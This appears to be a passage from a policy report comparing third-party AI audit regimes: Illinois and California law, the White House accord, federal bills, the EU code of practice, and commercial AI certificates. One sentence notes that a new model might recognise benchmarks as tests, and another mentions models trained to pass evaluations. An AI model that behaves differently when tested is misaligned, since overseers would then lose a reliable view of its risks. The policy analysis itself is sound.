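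The agency estimated that running a 2025 version of the registry would cost $5 million to $10 million a year, according to the California Senate Committee on Appropriations' *AB 1405 (Bauer-Kahan)* (2025). If fees had to cover that cost and 20 auditors registered, each would pay $250,000 to $500,000 a year, which could drive out small non-profits. With 500 auditors, each would pay $10,000 to $20,000. The final law caps fees at the cost of administration, so the state can charge less and pay the difference itself.

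### The two states side by side

The table applies the tests from the privacy record to each state's rules.

| Test | Illinois | California |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | Ten compulsory topics, but developers set their own thresholds and promises | No official safety standard; auditors use recognised ones where they exist |
| Evidence | Right to see unredacted materials; no explicit right to test models or interview staff | No right of access, but registered auditors must report gaps |
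| Payment and selection | The developer chooses and pays; pay cannot depend on the result | The same for IVOs, with stricter conflict rules for registered auditors |
| Adverse findings | Public report with redactions; no duty on the auditor to alert the state | Report goes to the company; no duty to publish it or alert the state |
| Supervision | No approval or removal of auditors | The state can remove IVOs and registered auditors, but need not inspect their work |
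| Uptake | Compulsory for large developers | Voluntary |

Illinois does better on uptake and publication, while California does better on conflicts of interest and supervision. A developer could combine the two by hiring a California IVO for its Illinois audit, though it isn't required to. The IVO's designation would be good evidence of the "demonstrated competence" that Illinois requires. The timing is awkward, because California's criteria for IVOs are due in January 2028, the same month the Illinois audits begin.

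California's registry rules may not apply to such an audit either, since they seem to concern compliance with California law. They would apply if the auditor also checked the developer's compliance with SB 53, which would be an efficient use of the same evidence. Illinois allows the developer to forbid the auditor from keeping records, but doing so would then make it impossible for the auditor to obey California's ten-year rule.

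Even combining the Illinois and California requirements would not fix two of the privacy schemes' worst problems. Developers would still choose their auditors, and no public body would have to repeat any of the auditors' tests.

### Supporters and critics

Industry groups mainly objected that nobody was ready to do the audits the Illinois law required. NetChoice (2026), a trade association of internet companies, told legislators that the bill required "nonexistent infrastructure" and set an unrealistic timetable. Malackowski and Malackowski (2026), in *Illinois Ordered an Audit of AI Developers. Who Will Do It?*, likewise argue that the law describes a profession that does not exist. The NYU Stern Center calls this kind of argument weak, because developers and auditors have until 2028 to prepare.

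Standards are missing and auditors are scarce, as critics say, but the law covers only a handful of companies, and they can start early. Levi and colleagues suggest that developers consider a trial audit before the law requires one. The shortage is a better argument for approving auditors than for dropping the audits, because if competent auditors remain scarce, Illinois has no official list of approved auditors to stop a developer from hiring a weak one.

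Jeremy Kudon, who directs the American Innovators Network, called the audit the only part of the law that was not "defensible", since the rest was close to California's. He also said that major AI companies were essentially regulating themselves, according to *Pritzker signs AI regulation critics say harms innovation, ‘picks winners’* (Reed, 2026). Other critics said the law would make it harder for start-ups to enter the market, but the $500 million threshold largely addresses that complaint. Kudon's point about self-regulation is stronger, because each developer writes its own framework and picks its own auditor, and because Anthropic and OpenAI supported the bill.

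Their support does not prove that the law is weak. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection describes rules Anthropic proposed in June 2026 that were stricter in several ways. Evaluators would have access to a developer's most capable models and a right to reasonable answers to their questions. They would publish their view of whether the developer's risk report was adequate and its redactions were appropriate. Anthropic also suggested exploring licences for evaluators and pooled funding. Illinois could adopt all of these without changing which companies its law covers.

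Akerman, a law firm, compares the Illinois approach to federal securities law, in which the government requires companies to disclose information and leaves buyers to judge it. This suits insurers and large customers but protects other people less well, since someone harmed by a cyberattack may never have bought anything from the developer. Illinois Senate Democrats quote the bill's sponsor, Mary Edly-Allen, as saying it puts safeguards in place "before a preventable catastrophe occurs". Audits can help prevent a catastrophe only if somebody acts on the findings, and the Act gives no official the power to stop a release.

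California's laws attracted less criticism after legislators removed the commission. *Newsom Signs McNerney's Landmark Bill to Assess Artificial Intelligence Safety Risks*, from Sen. Jerry McNerney's office, describes SB 813 as a "voluntary flexible framework". Miranda Bogen of the Center for Democracy and Technology told CIO Dive that the two laws were a first step towards a system in which more audits are required or expected. She added that audits work best against a defined set of expectations, which SB 813 does not yet supply. OpenAI said it would prefer a federal requirement but called California's laws a step in the right direction.

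In a letter opposing the 2025 version of AB 1405, the California Chamber of Commerce and other business groups made the useful demand that auditors be professionals with recognised credentials who face consequences for misconduct or negligence. The final law partly meets this demand through its conflict-of-interest rules and the threat of removal, but it lets auditors register without proving their competence.

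*Trust but Verify*, a November 2026 report by Scott Singer, Marta Ziosi and eleven others for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, deals mainly with SB 53. It describes the law as a bargain in which companies design their own safety practices and disclose the evidence, while government bodies verify their claims. The report concludes that California will need to strengthen its "evaluation and assessment ecosystem" and ensure that the government receives enough information about serious incidents. It also identifies the level of detail in developers' frameworks as a choice that will shape the law's effects for years. That choice matters as much for Illinois, because an auditor can do little with a framework that contains no specific promises.

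Virginia may license AI auditors, which Illinois does not do. In 2026 its legislature passed HB 797, which directs the state's Joint Commission on Technology and Science to study the licensing of independent AI auditors and recommend legislation. In *These three states laid the foundation for third-party audits*, the Transparency Coalition expects a bill in early 2027 if the study goes as planned. That would be about a year before the first audits in Illinois.

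## Voluntary pledges, federal bills, European rules and AI certificates on sale

Illinois will not require an audit before January 2028, and California does not require one at all. Six AI developers have promised the White House that they will hire outside auditors by the end of 2026. The EU already expects outside tests of the most capable models, members of Congress have proposed federal rules, and several certifiers sell AI certificates that no law requires.

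### The White House accord

On 29 September 2026 President Donald Trump and six technology executives signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which is two pages long, including a page of signatures. Trump now calls AI "super intelligence". The executives came from Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia, according to Mascellino's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (2026). Microsoft and Amazon attended but did not sign, according to Stan's *‘This is a start’: Zuckerberg drafted the Trump AI accord* (2026).

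Free Press Journal's *US President Donald Trump, Tech Giants Sign 'Morally Binding' Frontier AI Safety* quotes the accord's text. Companies that train and deploy frontier models commit themselves to four things:

1. They will set up internal controls to monitor what their models can do and whether they behave as intended, especially in areas such as cybersecurity and biological and chemical threats. The controls should also stop models from hacking into other systems.
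2. An internal team will check that these controls work and that the company fixes any problems.
3. The company will "partner with an independent external auditor or evaluator", who will assess whether the controls "are operating as intended".
4. An independent committee of the board of directors will oversee this work and receive reports from the internal teams and the outside auditor.

The third commitment has the same weakness as the FTC's assessments of Facebook, because the auditor only has to judge whether the company's own controls work as the company intended. A company whose only control against cyberattacks is a filter that blocks 50 banned words could pass as long as the filter blocks all 50. The fourth commitment is more promising because the directors will at least hear about a finding from the auditor, even if managers would rather ignore it.

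The accord had no dates until 3 December, when the White House published deadlines that the companies had agreed with its AI task force. According to Stan's list, each company must hire an external auditor, form its internal team and announce a timetable for technical safety controls by 31 December 2026. By 31 January 2027 it must have minimum internal standards for those controls, and it will "aim" to hold a meeting of the board committee. The companies may therefore choose their auditors a month before they settle the standards that the auditors will use. An auditor could use that month to point out gaps in the draft standards, but if it helps to write them, it will later judge its own work.

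The accord leaves four other matters undefined:

- It does not specify who is qualified to be an auditor. A company could hire specialists in biological weapons or a consultancy that has never tested a model.
- It does not define independence, so an auditor might own shares in the company or sell it advice.
- It sets no date for finishing an audit, so signing a contract is enough to meet the December deadline.
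- It does not require anyone to publish the results.

The accord also creates no legal duties. Trump called it "morally binding" and said that AI companies should police themselves. The FTC could still act against a company that falsely claimed to have had an independent audit. But that claim would be harder to prove false than a claim to belong to a privacy scheme, because nobody has defined "independent".

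The accord mainly addresses one failure of privacy certification schemes, low participation, since most of the leading American developers have signed. It lets the companies write their own standards and choose lenient auditors, and nobody supervises the auditors.

### Anthropic's first evaluators

One company, Anthropic, has described how it plans to keep its promise. In October, *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that a team from METR had begun to receive access similar to an employee's and would publish its risk assessments. Anthropic also works with SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation, and the consultancy Accenture. It defines independence more clearly than the accord does, stating that evaluators should not own equity in the company they evaluate or depend on it financially or operationally.

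Accenture's position shows how hard this definition is to apply. According to Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026), the two companies each expect to invest at least $1 billion over five years to build capacity for this work. Accenture is large enough to survive losing one client, so it may depend less on Anthropic than a small specialist would. But it earns money by helping businesses and governments deploy AI, which gives it a reason to avoid findings that would discourage them. Anthropic acknowledges that there are no standards yet for what embedded evaluators may see or how they should report, and no settled way to fund them.

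### Auditors' objections and the case for pledges

Some of the accord's critics are auditors. Avani Desai runs Schellman, a firm that assesses companies' cybersecurity and AI practices. She calls the accord encouraging but argues that two developers could keep the same promise with audits of very different rigour (Desai, 2026, *Schellman CEO*). An auditor might agree to a narrow scope or examine controls it had helped design, and customers could still mistake its favourable report for a broad endorsement. She wants minimum qualifications for auditors, disclosure of conflicts of interest, published methods and independent checks on audit quality.

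Schellman sells the services that Desai discusses, as a note on her article discloses. Strict rules on qualifications would probably help established assessment firms and could exclude small non-profits that know more about AI models. Desai partly addresses this problem by arguing that audits need both technical evaluators and assurance professionals, and that neither background qualifies someone to assess everything. Anyone who reads the accord can also easily confirm her central criticism.

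Federal News Network's *I audit tech companies for a living* (2026), a commentary from another auditor's perspective, adds that credible rules would keep careless auditors from undercutting careful ones. The same concern came up with certifiers' fees. This argument is also self-interested, but auditors are well placed to know when competitors offer less work for less money.

Voluntary pledges can take effect faster than laws. The six companies have about three months between signing the accord and the deadline for hiring an auditor, while Illinois allowed 18 months between the governor's signature and the start of its audit requirement. A pledge also lets companies and auditors try different methods before a legislature writes one into law. This is useful because, as the Center for Democracy and Technology's *Proposals for Third-Party AI Assessment in 2026* (2026) points out, tests that reliably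 measure what assessors want to know are still very difficult to build. The signatories agreed to meet regularly to develop standards, and the accord allows for later legislation based on its commitments.

The Trump administration prefers this approach in principle. Vice President JD Vance praised working with AI companies instead of regulating them (Robles, 2026, *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord*). Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* reported that Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, stressed the need for public confidence in the technology. Companies gave similar reasons for the website seals of the 1990s, which they also offered as an alternative to legislation. Zuckerberg reportedly drafted the accord himself, much as online companies wrote the guidelines behind the early seals.

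The first audits under the pledges could still teach legislators a lot about costs, access and common disputes, but only if the companies publish enough for outsiders to compare the audits. The danger is that Congress will treat the existence of auditors as a reason to wait, as the FTC did with the seal programs in 1999.

### Federal bills

Congress has not yet required audits of AI developers. The best-known proposal is the FRONTIER Act, which would require the largest AI companies to submit their models to independent audits. In September 2026, Chris Lehane, OpenAI's chief global affairs officer, backed that requirement and other parts of the bill. OpenAI had not previously supported such a requirement at the federal level, according to CBS News' *OpenAI backs measure that would require independent audits of AI models*.

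Representative Lori Trahan has since revised the FRONTIER Act. *The strongest AI bills yet*, a December 2026 article in the AI policy publication Transformer, compares the revised bill with two other major proposals. All three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations of models and let the government block dangerous ones. None would override stronger state laws, so Illinois could keep its audits.

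The proposals differ in how much they rely on the government:

| Proposal | Main approach | What it could fix | What it could leave open |
|---|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act | Independent audits in the September version; a new regulator but no binding federal safety standards in the revised one | Low participation, and findings that nobody has the power to act on | Developers may still write the standard they have to meet |
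| MONITOR Act, from Senator Adam Schiff | Government approval before a developer releases an advanced model | Certificates that arrive after the harm | Dangerous use of a model inside the company before release |
| SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft | Government evaluators inside AI companies, and liability for harm that models cause to third parties without the developer intending it | Developers choosing their own examiners | Evaluators may grow close to the staff they work beside |

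An independent audit would be more useful under the FRONTIER Act than under the Illinois law if the new regulator could act on the auditor's findings. But without binding standards, an auditor might again have to judge a developer by its own promises. The other two proposals avoid some of the problems of private auditors by giving more of the work to the government, which would need enough specialists to do it.

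An earlier proposal, the *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026*, went further. This June discussion draft by Obernolte and Trahan, which is not one of the three current proposals, would have had licensed auditors judge whether a developer's safety framework was adequate, as well as whether the developer followed it. An adequate framework had to ensure that a model's expected benefits outweighed its catastrophic risks.

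This would have stopped a developer from passing just by keeping weak promises. But it would also have required auditors to weigh, for example, faster medical research against a small chance of a deadly pandemic. Two competent auditors could easily disagree, and a developer could improve its result by exaggerating the benefits. A regulator could make the auditor's job easier by setting the acceptable level of risk itself.

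None of the three current proposals had become law by 4 December 2026. The present Congress ends on 3 January 2027, and any bill that has not passed by then will have to be reintroduced.

### The EU's code of practice

The European Commission published its code of practice for general-purpose AI in July 2025. Signing is voluntary, but developers have duties under the EU's AI Act whether they sign or not, and they can follow the code to show that they comply. Its safety chapter covers models with "systemic risk". The Act presumes that a model has such risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ computing operations, a tenth of the Illinois threshold. Google, OpenAI and Anthropic signed the whole code, and xAI signed only the safety chapter. Meta, which later signed the White House accord, refused to sign.

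A developer that signs the safety chapter must test its models for systemic risks and have qualified independent evaluators test them too. Evaluators need expertise in the risk in question, experience testing models and good information security. The developer must give them adequate access, information and time. The developer may not store or analyse the inputs and outputs of their tests without permission, which makes it harder to train a model to pass those tests.

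A developer may go without outside evaluators in two cases:

- **The model is similar to a safe one.** The developer can show that the new model is at least as safe, for the risk in question, as an earlier model that meets the code's conditions for a safe reference. Among other things, the new model must not score higher on relevant benchmarks, and the developer must know of no difference likely to increase the risk.
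- **No qualified evaluator is available.** The developer has searched early, for example with a public call open for 20 business days, and still failed to appoint anyone. It must then allow for the extra uncertainty when it decides whether the risk is acceptable.

Both exceptions are reasonable. Repeating every outside test after a trivial update would waste scarce experts' time, and a rule that nobody can follow does not make models safer. But the developer makes the first judgment in each case. It might miss a dangerous difference between two models, especially if the new one recognises the benchmarks as tests. It might also fail to find an evaluator because it offered too little money or insisted on restrictive terms.

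The Commission's AI Office can check these judgments. A developer must send it a report on the model that includes any outside evaluators' reports or explains why there were none. Under the AI Act, the Commission can also evaluate models and impose fines of up to 3% of a developer's worldwide yearly turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. A 3% fine equals about eleven days of turnover, while a single Illinois penalty would equal minutes of turnover for a company like Anthropic.

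The EU's arrangement therefore guards against the weak supervision that let TRUSTe skip its reviews, if the AI Office has enough staff to read the reports closely. Developers choose their own evaluators, so capture remains possible. The outside evaluation also focuses on models rather than the whole company, so it could miss a manager overruling the safety team.

### Certificates already on sale

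AI companies can also buy certificates, mainly to satisfy business customers. The three below differ considerably, but the company being examined pays for each of them.

| Certificate | What the certifier examines | Who supervises the certifier | What a buyer could wrongly infer |
|---|---|---|---|
| ISO/IEC 42001 | How a company manages its AI work | National accreditation bodies, if the certifier is accredited | Its models have passed a safety test |
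| AIUC-1 | An AI agent's behaviour in tests, and the controls around it | AIUC, the company behind the standard | The model underneath is safe for every use |
| TRUSTe Responsible AI | A company's AI governance and use of data | No outside supervisor named on the sales page | A regulator has approved the company's AI |

ISO/IEC 42001 is an international standard for managing AI, published in December 2023. A certifier checks, for example, whether a company has assigned responsibility for AI, assesses its risks, carries out internal audits and corrects problems. The International Organization for Standardization helps write the standard but does not certify anyone. Certificates normally last three years, with a smaller check each year.

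The standard sets no maximum level of risk for an AI model. A developer could assess a serious risk carefully, record its decision to accept it and still meet the standard. The developer also defines which parts of its work the certificate covers, so the certificate can have the same kind of gap as SK Telecom's. Anthropic announced in January 2025 that it had obtained an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate from Schellman, Desai's firm. That certificate is evidence about how Anthropic manages AI, but it provides little evidence about whether a particular Claude model could help someone make a weapon.

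Accreditation guards against unsupervised certifiers like those in the early seal programs. Unaccredited firms can also issue certificates, so buyers should confirm that the certifier is accredited. The standard does not solve the problem of a company setting its own requirements.

AIUC-1 is a standard for AI agents, systems that carry out tasks with some independence, such as answering a customer and issuing a refund. It was developed by the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC), a start-up that also arranges insurance for AI agents. Certification to the standard includes technical tests every quarter. If a flaw appears at a random time, the next quarterly test will be about six weeks away on average, compared with six months for a yearly test. More frequent tests therefore guard against out-of-date seals like those ControlScan and TRUSTe left on websites, although they can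 catch only the flaws they are designed to detect.

Desai reports that AIUC and the American accountants' institute now offer AIUC-1 together with SOC 2, an accountants' examination of a company's controls over matters such as security. A SOC 2 examination is an attestation, like PwC's work for Facebook, except that the institute sets the criteria. Management still chooses many of the controls meant to meet those criteria, so AIUC-1's tests of the agent itself are a valuable addition.

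The accountants' institute tried quarterly checks with its WebTrust seal, but few websites bought it. AIUC-1 may do better because its buyers are businesses that can ask for a certificate before signing a contract, and because software can repeat many of the tests cheaply.

The insurance connection gives AIUC mixed incentives. It has a reason to be strict if bad certificates lead to expensive claims, but it also benefits from certifying more customers. An outside supervisor would make it easier to tell which incentive was stronger. AIUC-1 also leaves a gap for frontier AI, because a customer service agent could pass every test of how it handles refunds and private data even if the underlying model could help an expert carry out a cyberattack.

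TRUSTe now sells an AI certificate as well. It renamed itself TrustArc in 2017 but kept the old name for its seals. Its *Responsible AI Certification* lists seven areas of assessment, including safety, security, fairness, privacy and whether people can understand the system's decisions. The criteria draw on the EU's AI Act, ISO/IEC 42001 and guidance from the US standards agency, NIST. A company that passes receives a seal and a "Letter of Attestation".

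These criteria are much broader than those of TRUSTe's first seal, so the certificate covers more than disclosure, at least on paper. But a buyer cannot learn from seven broad headings how TrustArc tests for safety or what result would make a company fail. A customer could also read the seal as proof that a company complies with the EU's AI Act, because TrustArc offers the letter as a tool for "transparent regulatory compliance". A private certifier does not gain the authority to decide whether a company obeys a law by including some of that law's duties in its standard.

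TrustArc also helps applicants pass by identifying gaps in their practices, advising them on fixes and giving them templates. It then decides whether to certify them. This help may improve a company's practices, but TrustArc may then be judging policies based on its own templates, which is the kind of conflict Desai warns about.

The certificate includes an annual review, which is the promise the FTC accused TRUSTe of breaking. TrustArc does not name an outside body that inspects its reviews of AI companies. The FTC could sue if TrustArc skipped the reviews, but customers would have no easy way to find out. Before relying on the seal, a business customer should ask for the date of the last review, the systems it covered and the evidence TrustArc collected.
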